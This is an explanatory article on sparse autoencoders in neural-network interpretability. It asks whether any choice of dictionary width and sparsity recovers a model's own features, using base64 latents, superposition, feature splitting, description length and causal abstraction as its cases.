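# The right granularity for learned features in neural network interpretability

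## Features, sparse autoencoders and the question of level

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal activity. In a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, this activity consists of long lists of numbers computed for each word or fragment of a word. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across many numbers. Since 2023, a common tool for finding features has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns a set of patterns from the model's activity without human labels. How many patterns it learns, and how finely they divide up the text, depends on settings the researcher chooses. The question of granularity is whether one of these divisions reflects the model's own structure.

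Base64, a way of writing binary data such as an e-mailed picture as letters, digits, plus signs and slashes, is a small example. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on the same small language model. The smallest SAE had 512 learned units, or latents, and exactly one responded to base64. It seemed to be active on every token of a base64 string (tokens are the fragments into which software splits text before the model processes it). An SAE with 4,096 latents had three for base64, which together were active on about the same tokens. An SAE with 16,384 latents had many more for base64.

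One of the three latents was active mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. A model might treat digits separately because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is almost never followed by another digit. The third latent made no sense to the researchers until they noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. They then worked out that it was active on base64 that decodes to plain ASCII text, a distinction nobody had been looking for.

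The model was the same for each SAE, so it is unclear whether it has one base64 feature, three, or dozens. The small SAE may have merged features that the model keeps separate, or the larger SAE may have split a single feature because it had more latents available. There may also be no fact of the matter. The letter and digit latents raise the probability of largely the same next tokens, which suggests a single feature, but the digit latent raises the probability of further digits much less, which suggests separate ones.

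### Directions and superposition

The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons. Each token therefore produces 512 numbers, and one can treat these as the coordinates of a point, or vector, in a space of 512 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons. Most work on features assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each property of its input along a direction of its own, and that the activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions for whatever properties are present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write it as

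$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{d} \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ is the amount of property $j$ in the input (such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog"), and $w_j$ is the direction for that property. The best-known support comes from older work on word vectors. Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction.

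The hypothesis takes the list of properties as given, and it can hold for one list and fail for another. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features. The hypothesis might hold for a list that includes "base64", and it might also hold for a list that replaces "base64" with "base64 letter" and "base64 digit", particularly if the directions for those two properties lie close together.

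A network layer may well represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, when one feature is active, the others look slightly active too. This interference is tolerable if each feature is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training tiny networks to pass five artificial features through two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

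An example from Shi and colleagues shows why rarity matters. Three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first feature is present, with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the feature strengths exactly. If all three features are present with equal strength, the three vectors cancel, and no method can distinguish the result from an input with no features.

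Superposition would explain why single neurons are such poor units of analysis. One neuron in the model of Bricken and colleagues responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The neuron that best matches Arabic script responds to a range of non-English languages. One latent of the 4,096-latent SAE is much more specific. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. One researcher also scored 162 neurons and latents without knowing which were which, to check that the team had not simply picked good cases. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning that he could not form a guess about them. The median for latents was 12, on a scale where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

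Training a network without superposition does not ensure that its features can be read directly from individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained such networks, including some in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still responded to unrelated things. A simple example shows why. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of context, each with a different correct next token, and a single on-off neuron. If the neuron responds to only one kind, the network predicts that kind correctly but must guess among three tokens for the rest, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to two kinds, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The set of contexts a neuron responds to can therefore reflect what lowers the loss rather than a natural division of the subject matter.

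### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE replaces the neurons with a learned set of directions, usually many more of them than the layer has dimensions. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector $x$ into one number for each latent:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

$W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from these numbers:

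$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a decoder direction, the vector that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and all the directions together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activation vectors (8 billion in this case):

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

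The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is a sparsity penalty that pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Every $d_i$ has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without increasing sparsity, by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) presents nearly the same design, developed in parallel, but uses a single matrix for both the encoder and the decoder.

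This standard form is the ReLU SAE. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latent activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold, leaving its activation unchanged above the threshold and setting it to zero below.

Width and L0 matter most for granularity. Width is the number of latents in the dictionary; Bricken and colleagues varied it from 512 to 131,072, always for the same 512 neurons. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, and a larger $\lambda$ lowers it. The researcher controls both, and together they largely determine the dictionary's resolution, meaning how finely it divides concepts. Bricken and colleagues looked for a way to choose the right settings from the data. They hoped the best dictionary would minimise the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but that quantity did not generally track how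 interpretable or how sparse the results were. They relied instead on a mix of reconstruction error, how often latents were active, tests on toy models and manual inspection.

An example with invented numbers shows how a dictionary's width affects reconstruction. Suppose a layer with two neurons has activation vector $(5, 0)$ on a base64 letter and $(3, 4)$ on a base64 digit, ignoring offsets. A dictionary with only one latent might use the direction halfway between them, $(0.894, 0.447)$, for both encoding and decoding. On the letter, the latent's activation is $5 \times 0.894 = 4.47$, and the reconstruction is $4.47 \times (0.894, 0.447) = (4, 2)$. On the digit, the activation is $3 \times 0.894 + 4 \times 0.447 = 4.47$, so the reconstruction is also $(4, 2)$. The squared error is 5 in both cases, and the reconstruction no longer distinguishes the letter from the digit.

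An autoencoder with two latents can have decoder directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and encoder weights $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$. The activations are then 5 and 0 for the letter and 0 and 5 for the digit, and both reconstructions are exact. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss on either token is 0.5, compared with about 5.45 for the single latent, although only one latent is active in each case.

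But a token might contain both a letter and a digit, and its vector might be the sum of the other two, $(8, 4)$. The two-latent dictionary needs both latents to reconstruct this vector and has a loss of 1.0. The one-latent dictionary also reconstructs it exactly, with a loss of about 0.89. If more than about 98 percent of tokens were like this, the coarser dictionary would have the lower average loss, even though the layer had not changed.

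### Three definitions of a feature

A good definition of "feature" should determine how many features there are. Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions and warn against committing to any of them too early.

The loosest definition counts any function of the input as a feature, so it allows features at every level of granularity. "Base64" qualifies, as do "base64 digit" and "base64 digit or the word Tuesday". Elhage and colleagues object that "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of features, and that this definition does not distinguish between the two cases.

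One could instead count only the properties that people can understand. That excludes the oddities, but "base64" and "base64 digit" both still qualify, so it does not settle the level where people have names for both the general property and the particular one. Where they have only one name, the level depends on human vocabulary, which changes. For example, base64 that encodes ASCII text became an understandable property of this model's input when somebody decoded the strings. Elhage and colleagues raise a different concern, that a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, may rely on some chemical structure that nobody yet understands.

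The working definition in "Toy Models of Superposition" is that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors appear in many vision models, so curves count as a feature. The definition suggests an experiment, and for base64 there is already some evidence. In earlier work on small language models built to have cleaner neurons, the Anthropic group found a neuron for base64, which Bricken and colleagues match with the single base64 latent in their 512-latent dictionary. This favours treating base64 as one broad feature. But a larger network might also dedicate neurons to narrower properties, such as base64 digits, and the definition would then count both the broad and the narrow properties as features.

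Elhage and colleagues admit in a footnote that their definition is trickier than it seems. Each feature should get its own neuron in a large enough network, but a network of any size can still have a large fraction of its features in superposition, so the definition is of little help with features that researchers have only hypothesised. It is also hard to apply to the three base64 latents, because it refers to networks larger than the one under study, and these latents came from a layer with 512 neurons.

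### The "true features" conjecture

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would find. In their picture, these "true features" often form tight clusters with similar directions, and a dictionary too small to list them all covers each cluster with fewer, less specific latents. On this hopeful reading of the base64 result, the single base64 latent is a summary, the three latents are a better summary, and a large enough dictionary would give the full list. The exact width would then matter less than it seems to, because even a small dictionary would give a fair outline of the model.

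Cunningham and colleagues formalise a similar idea. They suppose that each activation vector is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth network features", and they aim to learn a dictionary of directions that includes a close match for every one of these features. Elhage and colleagues hoped that anyone who could list all of a network's features could begin to rule out certain kinds of harmful behaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought to test for. They also recognised that, while one can count the neurons in a network without superposition, someone has to choose the number of latents in an SAE before training it.

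The main evidence that latents reflect something real came from finding similar ones in a second model. Bricken and colleagues trained another language model from a different random start, trained an SAE on it, and looked for the closest counterpart of each latent. The median correlation between counterparts was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, and the latent for base64 letters had a counterpart at 0.85. This makes it hard to dismiss latents as accidents of a single training run. It is much weaker evidence about the right level of granularity, because both SAEs had 4,096 latents and the same training settings, and two SAEs can agree closely at one resolution without that resolution being special. Accuracy didn't point to an obvious stopping point either, since the SAE with 4,096 latents preserved 79 percent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions and the one with 131,072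 preserved 94.5 percent.

Bricken and colleagues themselves suggested that some features might be curved surfaces or other shapes with more than one dimension, which no finite list of single directions describes uniquely. This could explain why latents kept splitting as dictionaries grew, and it would mean that the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed question. Researchers have since moved towards this view. SAEs had been scaled up to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists feature splitting among the method's failure modes.

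Some of the confusion comes from the word "feature", which Bricken and colleagues use both for the units that an SAE learns and for whatever in the model those units are supposed to capture. It is safer to use three terms. A concept is a property of the input that a person can name, such as "digit inside base64". A latent is one learned unit of an SAE, and the dictionary of 4,096 latents has one that roughly fits this concept. A feature is a unit in which the network itself represents something, and neither the concept nor the latent guarantees that a matching feature exists.

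Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish reading a property off the activations from identifying the direction that the network uses for it. A property can be readable even when its direction is impossible to identify. Good scores for an SAE do not show that it has found the directions the network uses, either. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

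## What would make one level privileged

Deciding whether "base64" or "base64 digit" is the model's own unit requires a standard for what makes a unit the model's own, and at least five are in use. The right units might be indivisible ones that form a unique and complete list, ones that reappear whenever somebody trains a new SAE, ones that the rest of the model uses, ones that give the shortest description of the activations, or ones that match human concepts. A dictionary can meet one of these standards and fail another, so two people who disagree about the right level may only be applying different standards.

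### Canonical units

The most demanding standard comes from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no rival set does the job equally well), complete (it leaves out no feature that the explanation needs) and atomic (none of its members breaks down into smaller ones).

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The nine latents are complete but not atomic, because each can be split into a colour and a shape. The three colour latents alone would be atomic but incomplete, because they leave out shape. A set of features can also be complete and atomic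 without being unique. If a model stores a position on a map, a north–south direction and an east–west direction describe it fully, but so do two diagonal directions, and neither pair is more basic than the other.

Bricken and colleagues hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal "true features", which would be canonical units. Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs find such units, because in their experiments smaller dictionaries missed features and latents in larger ones often broke down into parts. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that suits the task. Their results are stronger evidence that SAEs fail to find canonical units than that no such units exist. In the colour and shape example, the larger SAE misses the six basic features even though they exist by construction.

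### Stability and causal use

A level of division is stable if training another SAE produces essentially the same latents, judged by their decoder directions or by the inputs that activate them. The new SAE can differ in its random initialization, width or training text, and a dictionary may be stable under one of these changes but not another. Stability across widths bears most directly on granularity, but the match found by Bricken and colleagues did not test it. The colour and shape network would fail such a test, because a dictionary that grows from six latents to nine may lose all six basic features, even though they are canonical.

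Stability is also easy to achieve on its own. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, normally returns the same directions every time it is run on the same data, but the later layers of the network need not respond to any of those directions separately.

A unit meets the causal standard if changing only that unit changes the network's later computation in the way the unit's description predicts. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a chat model's refusals of harmful requests to set out how much different kinds of evidence can support. If a researcher can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, that layer contains information about refusal, but the model might not use it there. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the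 layer has a causal effect under the conditions tested. This does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Claiming that a particular change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt requires still stronger evidence.

Joshi and colleagues place the usual SAE result at the weakest of these levels because it gives a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the data well but doesn't establish that the set is unique. More generally, they argue that evidence narrows the possible explanations to a class whose members the available tests cannot tell apart. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

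Canonical units could fail the causal standard too. A layer might have an atomic feature for a token's position in the line that no later layer uses. Several levels can also pass, since editing "base64" and editing "base64 digit" may both have the predicted effects. A causal test can therefore eliminate some candidate levels but may not narrow them to one.

### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to choose between dictionaries by counting bits, the binary digits needed to send a message. Suppose that one person wants to send a layer's activations to another who already has the SAE's decoder. For each token, the sender has to name the active latents and give the strength of each. This takes at most about

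$$\mathrm{DL} \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, where DL is the description length, $D$ is the width, $B$ is the number of bits used for one strength, and $\log_2 D$ is the number of bits needed to pick out one latent from $D$. The best dictionary is the one with the shortest description among those that keep the reconstruction error below a set limit.

Both extremes are expensive. A very narrow dictionary needs many active latents to reach the required accuracy, and each costs bits. A very wide one needs fewer, but naming each of them takes longer, much as phone numbers get longer in a bigger city. Here are three dictionaries with invented numbers, all with the same reconstruction error and with 7 bits for each strength:

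| Width | L0 | Bits per active latent | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100 | 7 + 10 = 17 | 1,700 |
| 16,384 | 40 | 7 + 14 = 21 | 840 |
| 1,048,576 | 35 | 7 + 20 = 27 | 945 |

The dictionary with a million latents has the lowest L0, but the one with 16,384 gives the shortest description. Each doubling of the width adds one bit per active latent, so doubling from 16,384 shortens the description only if it lowers L0 by more than about 4.5 percent.

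Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to an SAE for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. With 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the SAE needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 raw numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the opposite extreme, they imagine a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one is active at a time, and calculate that this takes 13,993 bits. But they get this figure by multiplying two terms that their formula adds, and adding them gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description, although the comparison favors it because it captures only 93 percent of the variance in the activations, while the alternatives lose nothing. The calculation also leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder. For an ordinary SAE these are negligible when spread over billions of tokens, but a dictionary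 with an entry for every possible text would require an impractical number.

Their experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different widths and values of L0, then compared the description lengths, in bits, of those that reached the same error. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments of digits. Very wide, very sparse ones learned near-copies of whole digits from the collection. The shortest description lay in between, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging but limited, because the SAEs described pictures rather than the activity of a language model, and the case for strokes as the right parts rests largely on how sensible they look. People also have a useful concept of a whole "7", which the shortest description splits into strokes.

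The same reasoning gives a rule for when a latent for a combination is worth having. Suppose two properties are each present in 10 percent of inputs. If they are independent, they occur together in 1 percent. By the formulas of Ayonrinde and colleagues, two latents then have an L0 of 0.2 and need 0.938 bits per input. Adding a third latent for the combination, with the original two silent whenever it is active, lowers L0 to 0.19 but raises the description length to 0.954 bits. A sparsity penalty therefore favors the extra latent even though it makes the description longer. If the two properties occur together in 8 percent of inputs, the three latents need only 0.685 bits, so the extra latent improves both sparsity and description length. It shortens the description whenever the properties occur together in more than about 2.5 percent of inputs.

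Description length differs from the other standards because the frequencies in its rule come from the text. Suppose that nearly every blue thing in a corpus is a square. The shortest dictionary then includes "blue square", even if the network has separate atomic features for colour and shape and its later layers use them separately. If the corpus had more varied shapes, the shortest dictionary for the same network would list colour and shape separately. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for a method that learns from pairs of texts. If the texts in every pair differ in both sentiment and topic, the method cannot recover either one on its own.

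A tree that keeps both a general concept and a specific one can give a shorter description than either level alone. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider the concepts "animal" and "bird". An ordinary SAE tends to have one latent for birds and another for all other animals. A sender could instead report whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. If 20 percent of inputs mention an animal and 5 percent mention a bird, the two-step code takes 0.884 bits, compared with 0.896 for the separate latents. The two-step code is always shorter, although its L0 is higher because a bird activates two latents.

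Using description length also requires choosing how much error to allow. Allowing more error may well produce a coarser dictionary, so choosing the tolerance partly replaces choosing the width. In practice, finding the shortest description also requires training and comparing many SAEs.

Ayonrinde and colleagues cite a precursor to this idea, a note by the Anthropic group in which a measure of information changed direction at the correct dictionary size on artificial data. On a real model, as described above, the group's total-information measure was a poor guide. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, later built compression into a general account of explanation, on which understanding something involves finding a shorter way to state it. They add that compression is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original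 and explains nothing. The 2024 paper had already addressed this problem by separately requiring that one can understand each latent on its own and then combine the explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, still uses the number of bits to measure how concise an SAE explanation is.

### Human concepts and the strong feature hypothesis

A latent matches a human concept if a short description in words predicts when it will be active on new text. This standard is the easiest to apply, because a person or another language model can write and check the description, but it is a poor guide to whether a latent meets the other standards. Shi and colleagues point out that the network need not use a feature that people can describe well. The latent for base64 that decodes to ASCII text meets the human standard, but the dictionary of 512 latents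 has no latent for it alone. Joshi and colleagues also cite work by Heap and colleagues in which automated descriptions scored well even on random structure.

People also have concepts at many levels. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong*, asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is more or less simple than "dog". The post distinguishes premises behind SAE research that people often conflate. Smith wrote it in his own name while working on SAEs at Google DeepMind.

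Smith regarded superposition as a fairly uncomplicated premise. The linear representation hypothesis is harder to pin down because it has a weak and a strong version. Smith's weak version holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions in its activation space, while the strong version holds that all or the vast majority are. He considered the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, since finding many features that are directions does not show that all or nearly all features are. Monosemanticity is a separate premise, which holds that each direction stands for a single thing that a person can understand in isolation. It could be false even if the strong linear hypothesis were true. For instance, a program that repeats a step several times keeps a counter, and a network might devote a direction to such a counter. The counter could be as atomic as anything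 in the network, but it would match no property of the input and would make sense only to someone who understood the procedure around it.

If the strong linear hypothesis and monosemanticity both hold, a large enough catalogue of features would be a complete description of the model. Smith called this the strong feature hypothesis. He doubted that many researchers would defend it outright, but thought some of their plans relied on it, particularly the plan to list every feature and check whether each is safe.

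One of Smith's objections bears on granularity. In small open models from the Pythia family, he looked at latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. They did this within the grammatical task he was studying, but over the whole dataset, many of them were most active in narrower contexts. A latent can look coarse or fine depending on whether one examines its role in a particular computation or the texts on which it is most active. Smith concludes that a feature's meaning lies in its use in the network, and that this use need not be the same everywhere.

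Another objection is that a network may contain knowledge that no feature represents. Smith takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program can follow the rule for moving a knight without storing the rule anywhere, because many smaller behaviours together amount to following it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, and the reason for the choice may then exist only in the search as a whole. No level of division would turn up a feature for such knowledge.

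Smith thinks most uses of SAEs don't need the strong claims. Superposition and the weak linear hypothesis are probably enough for SAEs to be useful. They are enough for finding examples of worrying features, but guaranteeing that none remain requires much more. Judging latents by how well people can interpret them assumes monosemanticity, even if the researcher doesn't realize it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) identifies a further assumption in the design of SAEs, that features are stored along directions and can also be read back linearly. None of these premises establishes a privileged level. Even if every feature were a direction, "dog" and "greyhound" might each have a direction, and claiming that only one of them is basic would need a separate argument.

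One commenter replied that existing methods could not distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people cannot interpret. The response was that a structure with a clear job in the network that does not fit the model of single directions would count against the hypothesis. Another commenter argued that if a network combines two properties freely, it helps to keep them in separate parts of the space, and that if the network must make a yes-or-no decision about one of them, the boundary of that decision picks out a direction. This is a fair argument for directions where both conditions hold, but it leaves open which properties a network combines and decides on. Smith also noted that strong versions of the hypothesis seem to predict an abrupt change when researchers vary an SAE's settings and it reaches the true features. He knew of no evidence for such a change, even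 in toy models, though the artificial-data result that Ayonrinde and colleagues cite looks like a partial exception.

In a later review of his post, Smith wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong. He had come to think that any version that includes monosemanticity fails because it leads to an infinite regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must then explain how the feature understands the concept. He found a version without claims about human interpretation more defensible, but remained sceptical. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits his distinction with making the strong linear hypothesis easier to test, and reports several studies that contradict that hypothesis by finding nonlinear features.

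### Vehicle and content

Separating the two senses of "feature" resolves some of the disagreement. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows the distinction between the vehicle and the content of a representation from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as a direction in activation space. The content is what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A written word is likewise a vehicle, and its meaning is its content.

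For vehicles, granularity concerns how many internal states the rest of the network responds to separately, and for contents, how specific the represented thing is. The answers can differ. The strength of activation along a single direction might represent temperature, so that one vehicle carries a range of contents. Conversely, Ayonrinde and colleagues mention dozens of latents that represent the letter "P" in different contexts. If the network has a separate state for each latent, it has many vehicles with nearly the same content.

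It is also unclear what determines a state's content. Williams and colleagues ask what would make a state represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things, and whether the answer lies in the inputs that produce the state or in the behaviour that follows from it. The base64 letter and digit latents differ in content if judged by their inputs, but much less if judged by their effects on the next token. Somebody could therefore accept every measurement Bricken and colleagues made and still count either one content or two.

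### Can several levels be correct?

Williams and colleagues also reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. In biology, a neuron's firing is a single event in an account of a brain circuit and a whole mechanism in an account of ion channels, and the two accounts are compatible. They conclude that researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and control, and that different purposes may call for different ones. The biological comparison fits base64 well, since the letters and digits nest inside the broader category, but it fits colours and shapes less well, because "blue" and "blue square" cut across each other. For such cases, Williams and colleagues point to the broader view that science often needs several cross-cutting models.

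Geiger and colleagues' causal abstraction framework makes the idea of several correct levels more precise. A researcher pairs each variable in a simple description with internal states of the network. The description is a correct abstraction if changing a variable always leads to the same outcome as changing the matching states.

Two descriptions can both pass this test. Suppose one has a single on-off variable for base64, and the other distinguishes letters, digits and everything else. If the outcome is whether the network predicts that the base64 string will continue, switching from the letter state to the digit state might make no difference, and both descriptions would be correct. If the outcome is whether the network predicts another digit, the coarser description fails, because "on" covers two states with different results. A description with a variable for "base64 digit or the word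 Tuesday" would fail even for the first outcome.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a less permissive view, arguing that each model has a unique idealised explanation in terms of its own internal structures, and that a faithful explanation should match the model's activations at each layer as well as its final output. This rules out an explanation that gives the right output but the wrong intermediate activations. But the six colour and shape latents can reconstruct the same activations at every layer as the nine combinations, so this requirement can't be used to choose between them.

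Causal abstraction therefore doesn't require us to pick either "base64" or "base64 digit" as the only correct feature, but we still have to choose which variables and outcomes to use. Correctness alone can't settle that choice, because a complete list of neuron values passes every test, as does a description whose only variable is the network's final output, and neither explains much. A better candidate for a privileged level is the coarsest description that stays correct for a given set of outcomes. That level would still depend on human judgment, even if the outcome were the model's full list of next-token probabilities rather than something chosen for a human purpose. Almost any change inside the network shifts those probabilities slightly, so someone would have to decide which shifts are small enough to ignore.

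## How width and sparsity change the features found

When Bricken and colleagues widened their dictionary, the latents for many concepts, including base64, split into narrower ones. A latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose was replaced by several, including one for "the" in topology and abstract algebra and another for "the" in complex analysis. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* uses the standard example of a "mathematics" latent that splits into "algebra", "geometry" and other branches, and adds that general latents can also fail to activate in some cases where narrower ones activate instead.

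In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three dictionaries on activations from halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Some chemical elements had their own latent only in the largest dictionaries. This may be weak evidence about how the model stores elements. A rarely mentioned element adds little to the total reconstruction error, so giving it a latent reduces that error less than giving one to a more common concept that still lacks one.

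The change in resolution across the three dictionaries was also smaller than the change in width. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2 percent in the smallest, so a 32-fold increase in width produced only about 11 times as many active latents. Over the range the team tested, the training loss fell roughly as a power law in the computing budget, a curve with no kink to indicate that the list of features was complete.

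A wider dictionary can add features but also lose or narrow some that a smaller one found. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* looked at 22 latents that Anthropic had listed as relevant to safety in its smallest dictionary, and by the post's informal tally only 7 recurred in the largest. Some of the closest matches were narrower. For example, the closest match for "descriptions of making weapons or drugs" covered only how to make drugs. The tally is rough because it compares short descriptions of the latents.

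### Two explanations

Features might split because the model has fine structure that only a wide dictionary has room for, as the "true features" conjecture predicts. They might also split because the training objective rewards finer division regardless of what the model does. Both causes could apply to the same dictionary.

Texts about algebra and geometry use different words, so their activation vectors will differ for that reason alone, and almost any method that groups similar vectors would probably separate them. The narrower latents may therefore make sense as parts of mathematics without being strong evidence of real structure. To know how much we can learn about the model from splitting, we first need to know how much splitting the objective would produce by itself.

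### One latent for every datapoint

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works this out for an idealised SAE whose encoder can assign whatever activations give the lowest loss. The loss is the usual sum of reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, which Dorrell writes as $2\lambda$ per unit of activation to simplify later formulas.

Suppose that two latents with decoder directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ are active on one datapoint, with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$. Together they add the vector $a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2$ to the reconstruction. A new latent that points along this vector can add exactly the same thing by itself, with an activation equal to the vector's length. Because each decoder direction has length 1, the triangle inequality gives

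$$\lVert a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 \rVert < a_1 + a_2$$

whenever the two directions differ. The reconstruction stays the same and the penalty falls. If the dictionary has latents to spare, the same replacement works for every other datapoint on which several latents are active. With unlimited width, a dictionary with one latent per datapoint is therefore an optimum, a result that Dorrell takes from older work by Bach and colleagues.

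A small example with invented numbers shows what this does to a general concept. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores mathematics along the first. Geometry adds a positive amount on the second neuron and algebra a negative amount, so a geometry text has the vector $(4, 3)$ and an algebra text has $(4, -3)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a unit of activation costs 0.2. For either text, three possible dictionaries give these losses, with the activations set to fit the text as closely as possible:

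| Dictionary | Active latents | Squared error | Total activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 1 | 9 | 4 | 9.8 |
| Mathematics, plus what is special to geometry and to algebra | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Geometry and algebra as wholes | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |

The dictionary that matches the construction, with one general latent and two specific ones, does worse than the dictionary with no latent for mathematics. If a researcher trained a one-latent SAE and a two-latent SAE on this layer, "mathematics" would seem to split into "geometry" and "algebra", even though the layer has a direction for mathematics.

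Dorrell proves more generally that, in an optimal dictionary, no latent can be active only when another specific latent is active. A "labrador" latent next to a "dog" latent breaks this condition because every labrador is a dog. This holds for any angle between the two directions, unless they are identical. An optimal dictionary must therefore replace the pair with mutually exclusive categories. So the disappearance of "base64" from a wider dictionary is not evidence that the model lacks a feature for base64.

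Enforcing sparsity differently doesn't remove the problem. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C2R* that TopK SAEs have the same preference as SAEs with a penalty on total activation. On the geometry text, a dictionary with separate latents for mathematics and for what is special to geometry needs two of the $k$ active latents. A dictionary with one latent for geometry as a whole needs only one, so it can use another latent to reduce some other error. The proof assumes that the two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, which is possible with a single merged latent only if the mathematics and geometry-specific parts keep the same ratio across inputs, as they do in the example.

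### What stops splitting earlier

The need for a fixed ratio explains why splitting can end before every datapoint has its own latent. Suppose a second geometry text has the vector $(8, 6)$. It points the same way as $(4, 3)$, so the same latent reconstructs it with twice the activation. Datapoints can share a latent if they lie on the same ray, a straight line running outwards from the SAE's offset. A text at $(4, 1)$, perhaps on topology, lies on a different ray. The geometry and algebra latents can reconstruct it together with a total activation of 5, but a latent of its own would need only 4.12, so another split lowers the total activation.

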